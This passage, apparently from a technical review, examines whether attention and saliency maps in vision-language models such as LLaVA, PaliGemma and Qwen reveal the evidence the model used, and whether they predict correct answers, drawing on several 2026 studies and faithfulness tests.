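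1. Remove the whole image and report how far the target falls. If it hardly changes, a heat map of image evidence has little to explain. If the question may be supplying the same evidence, remove patches and words together as well.
2. Report deletion and insertion curves with two different replacements, such as blur and a constant colour. Remove the lowest-scoring regions first in a separate run, and include random regions of the same size and shape.
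3. Delete the top region and have the model write a new answer several times. Compare how often the answer changes with how often it changes on the original photograph and after deleting a matched random region.
4. Swap the photograph, then ask about a different object in the original one. Report how much the map changes in each case.
5. If the weights are available, randomize the output head, the language model's layers and the image encoder separately. Report both the signed rank correlation and the overlap of the brightest regions, and treat the result as pass or fail instead of a way to rank methods.
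6. Report overlap with human annotations separately, as a measure of plausibility, and include answers for which the model may have relied on something outside the annotated object.

The first four tests don't require access to the model's internal states, although producing the map may. The first two need the probability of a fixed answer under edited inputs, and the third needs only newly written answers. The third test is especially important for a method that optimizes deletion or insertion, because it measures something the method did not directly optimize.

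## Whether a good map means a correct answer

A faithful map shows what an answer depended on, whether or not the answer is right. If a model misreads a red traffic light and answers "green", a faithful map still highlights the traffic light. Even so, people tend to trust an answer more when its map is concentrated on the right object.

Deletion tests can show whether the model used a region. Comparing the map with the image, or with a human annotation, can show whether that region is the right one. Neither the map nor the comparison can show whether the model read the region correctly, which is a separate question.

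### Sharp attention and correct answers

Mann and colleagues tested whether sharp attention goes with correct answers, using a set of measurements they call the VLM Reliability Probe. They applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged the attention from the answer's tokens to the image over all heads and tokens, then rescaled it so that the patches' shares $m_s$ sum to one. The spatial entropy is

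$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s.$$

Attention spread evenly over ten patches has an entropy of 2.3 (in natural logarithms), compared with 6.4 for attention spread evenly over all 576 of LLaVA's patches. To measure fragmentation, they kept the brightest patches that together held 30% of the attention, grouped the ones that touch, and counted the groups beyond the first, so a single bright area scores 0.

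The comparison of map sharpness with correctness covered 3,090 questions: 1,000 from POPE's adversarial split, 90 open-ended ones, and 2,000 about counting and spatial relations. Correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with a map's fragmentation (95% interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 with its entropy, so sharpness did not indicate whether an answer was correct on this set.

Neither measure uses the object's position, so the result cannot show whether a map on the right region makes a correct answer more likely. Pooling different kinds of question may also hide relationships within each kind. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper based on the same experiments, describes a case in which LLaVA-1.5 had to count three baseball players. Its attention formed three separate groups, the right pattern for the question, but it answered "Four" with a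 probability of 92%. About 15% of the errors that Mann and colleagues examined had compact attention on the relevant object. About 22% of correct answers had scattered attention, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy.

Low entropy can also come from an attention sink. In the main example of both papers, PaliGemma answers that a dog is not wearing a collar, although a red one is clearly visible. The entropy was 0.32, which by the formula means a single patch held at least 90% of the attention within the image. Mann and colleagues describe this as sharp attention on the dog, but a sink would give the same number. Even if the patch is on the dog, it may not contain the collar.

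### How attention can be necessary and uninformative

Masking the most attended patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points. Mann and colleagues report no comparison with masking random patches, so some of the loss may come from damaging the image.

*Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) includes that comparison for Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model that reasons before it answers. On questions about details in high-resolution images, the model answered 37.0% correctly with the evidence masked and 59.2% with an equal area masked elsewhere. Switching off the four attention heads that attended most selectively to the evidence lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than switching off four random heads in the same layers.

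Most other attention may matter much less. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced part of the learned attention weights with fixed values such as random noise, and performance stayed about the same or improved on most datasets. The two findings are compatible if performance depends mostly on a few heads.

Attention can be necessary for correct answers without predicting which answers are correct, if it is the same for right and wrong ones. Suppose a model attends to the right object in all of 100 questions and answers 80 correctly, but only 50 when the object is masked. The attention matters, but it can't be used to tell which 20 of the original answers were wrong.

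Those errors can arise after attention has delivered the information. Mann and colleagues used the logit lens to measure, layer by layer, how far the correct word's score was ahead of its closest rival's. At the layer where image information had its main effect, 48% to 82% of the growth in that lead came from feed-forward networks, which process each position separately and whose effects an attention map doesn't show.

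### Predicting correctness from internal states

Mann and colleagues also compared several ways of predicting whether an answer is correct. The table gives each method's AUROC on POPE's adversarial split, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy and fragmentation | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
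| Classifier on attention from all layers | 0.725 | – | – |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Classifier on one layer's hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The attention classifier is a neural network trained on answers labelled right or wrong. Its input for each answer was LLaVA's complete attention maps from all 32 layers, a total of 18,432 numbers. It scored 0.725, so attention does contain some information about correctness, though not in a form that a person could see in a heat map.

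The classifier on a hidden state did much better for two of the models, but its score depends on the layer. On LLaVA's last layer, a linear classifier reached only 0.620, below the attention classifier. The advantage was also smaller on the VQAv2 questions, where the hidden-state classifier scored 0.745 for LLaVA and 0.795 for PaliGemma. PaliGemma's own answer probability did better, at 0.892. Such a classifier is useful for flagging likely errors when labelled answers are available for training, but it doesn't show which part of the image the model misread.

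### The right region and a wrong answer

*Seeing but Not Believing*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, measures where attention falls in the image for right and wrong answers. It uses questions from VisualCoT, a dataset in which people drew boxes around the evidence for each answer, and labels an image patch as evidence if it overlaps a box. It then compares the average attention on evidence patches with that on other patches in each layer. In six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the deep layers gave evidence patches more attention than other patches, whether the answer was right or wrong.

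These averages don't show how often a model attended to the evidence before answering wrongly, since a few cases with very strong attention could raise the whole curve. *R3Sieve* (Cao, Zhang et al., 2026) provides a count for V\*Bench, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs. The paper treats an object as covered if, in at least one of 36 layers, the brightest tenth of the grid cells contained at least half of the object's box and the attention there was strong enough.

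| Model | Wrong answers | With every annotated object covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 35 | 28 (80.0%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33 | 31 (93.9%) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 52 | 44 (84.6%) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 51 | 41 (80.4%) |

The criterion is easy to meet by chance. A random tenth of the image has about a 10% chance of covering a tiny object. If each of 36 layers covered a random tenth, independently of the others, at least one would cover the object 1 − 0.9³⁶ ≈ 98% of the time. The true chance level is lower, because real layers resemble each other and the condition on strength makes coverage less likely. But without an estimate of that level, the percentages are weak evidence that the models had found the object.

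A deletion test by Cao and colleagues is more informative. They greyed out the object in 115 questions about its attributes and measured how far the right option's logit fell relative to that of the strongest alternative. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the fall was 13.3 greater than after greying out an equal area elsewhere. For the 15 questions the model had answered wrongly, the difference was only 1.5, though still clearly above zero. The object supported the right answer even in these cases, but far more weakly, so "seeing" may overstate what the model did.

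Wang and colleagues have the clearest evidence that a model can be given the right region and still answer incorrectly. After the encoder had processed the full image, they kept only the visual tokens inside the evidence boxes. Qwen3.5-4B then answered 60.7% of the questions correctly, about the same as with all the tokens (60.1%) and far more than with an equal area of other tokens (38.0%). The boxes contained most of what the model could use, but it got 39% of the questions wrong.

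Some errors have nothing to do with the image. When Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B close-ups of the annotated objects, reordering the answer options still changed its answer to 16 of the 191 questions.

### Making the evidence easier to use

If a model finds the evidence but fails to use it, emphasizing that evidence should help. *Seeing but Not Believing* tests this by selecting the 10% of layers whose attention best matches the annotated evidence in 100 examples. For each new question, it averages those layers' attention into a map, smooths the map, and darkens the image outside the areas of high attention. The model then answers from the edited image.

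Across eight models and four sets of questions about text in images, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.67 points. The largest gain was 11.1 points, for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. But for this model and three others, the maps came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B because extracting their own attention took too much memory. LLaVA-NeXT's gain therefore doesn't show that it had found the evidence on its own. The four models that used their own maps gained 5.5 points on average, so the method doesn't depend on using another model's maps.

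The edited images also came with a new instruction to use only words from the picture, especially the highlighted ones. That instruction alone could improve exact matches on reading tasks. A control with a more general instruction to focus on the relevant evidence gained almost nothing, but its instruction didn't limit answers to words from the picture.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, studied models that read long texts as images and found that attention to the relevant passage was almost as strong for wrong answers as for right ones. They then enlarged the passage by half without changing the instruction, using the passage's known location instead of an attention map. On 1,000 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. Enlargement changed 21.9% of all answers from wrong to right and 5.5% from right to wrong.

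Zeng and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using the evidence, not finding it. But larger letters are also easier to recognize, so the original errors may have come from misreading the correct passage. Under either explanation, a map can be bright on the correct passage even when the answer is wrong.

### When location does predict correctness

Averaging over all heads can hide a relationship between attention and correctness that exists in a few of them. Wang and colleagues selected heads that attend to annotated evidence, without using correctness to choose them. In six models that answer directly, they measured the share of these heads' image attention that fell on the evidence. This share was 4 to 11 percentage points higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and nine of the differences were statistically clear.

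With Qwen2.5-VL-3B on V\*Bench, accuracy was 63.4% for the quarter of questions with the lowest share and 90.7% for the quarter with the highest. The correlation was still only 0.24, because many answers were correct despite a low share.

A training experiment provides some evidence that this relationship is causal. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to direct these heads toward an object whenever its reasoning stated a fact about that object. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.9) compared with otherwise identical training, but most errors remained.

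These findings show that "attention doesn't predict correctness" is too broad a conclusion. They don't contradict the correlation of 0.001, which concerned how sharp attention was over all heads.

### Larger models and better maps

The VLM Reliability Probe covered only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The later studies include newer models, and one with 32 billion parameters, and they also find that models can attend to the relevant evidence and still answer wrongly. None of these studies measures attention in the leading closed models, because their internal states are not public. Those models may make fewer reading errors, but finding a region is still different from reading it correctly.

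All these studies use attention weights, which are often poor attributions. A more faithful map would better show whether the model used a region, but it might not better predict whether the answer is correct. If the model uses the right traffic light but misreads it, a more faithful map would highlight the same light more clearly. It might help more when the model uses the wrong object. A researcher could test this by making maps with a removal method such as EAGLE for both right and wrong answers, then checking whether their overlap with annotated evidence predicts correctness better than the overlap of attention maps does.

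### What a user can infer

A map on the wrong region is a reason for caution, but the answer may still be correct. In Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-4B on V\*Bench, the model answered 162 of 191 questions correctly (85%). Before it began to reason, the selected heads gave the evidence more than an even share of attention in 80% of the correct cases and 55% of the wrong ones. These figures imply that accuracy was about 89% when the evidence got more than an even share and 71% when it didn't. The model may have answered correctly despite a misplaced map by using the surroundings or finding the evidence later. A user should first rule out a sink or a misaligned grid, then delete the highlighted region to see whether the answer depends on it.

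A map that highlights the right region makes it less likely that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, but the model may still have misread what is there. Invented objects can attract as much attention as real ones, so a clear bright spot doesn't prove that the named object exists. A useful next step is to test the reading by asking again with a close-up, changing the order of the options or sampling several answers. In Mann and colleagues' tests, answers on which all ten samples agreed were correct 90.8% of the time. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct, though, because a model can repeat the same misreading.

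When a map highlights no particular region, the answer may come from the text, from the scene as a whole or from evidence that appears in several places. Removing the entire image separates the first case from the other two. If the model reasons in writing, the map may also have been computed for the wrong word. In Qwen3.5-4B, the selected heads attended clearly more to an object than to an equal area of background while the model was stating a fact about the object, but showed no such difference at the final answer. In that case, the map for the sentence describing the object is more useful.
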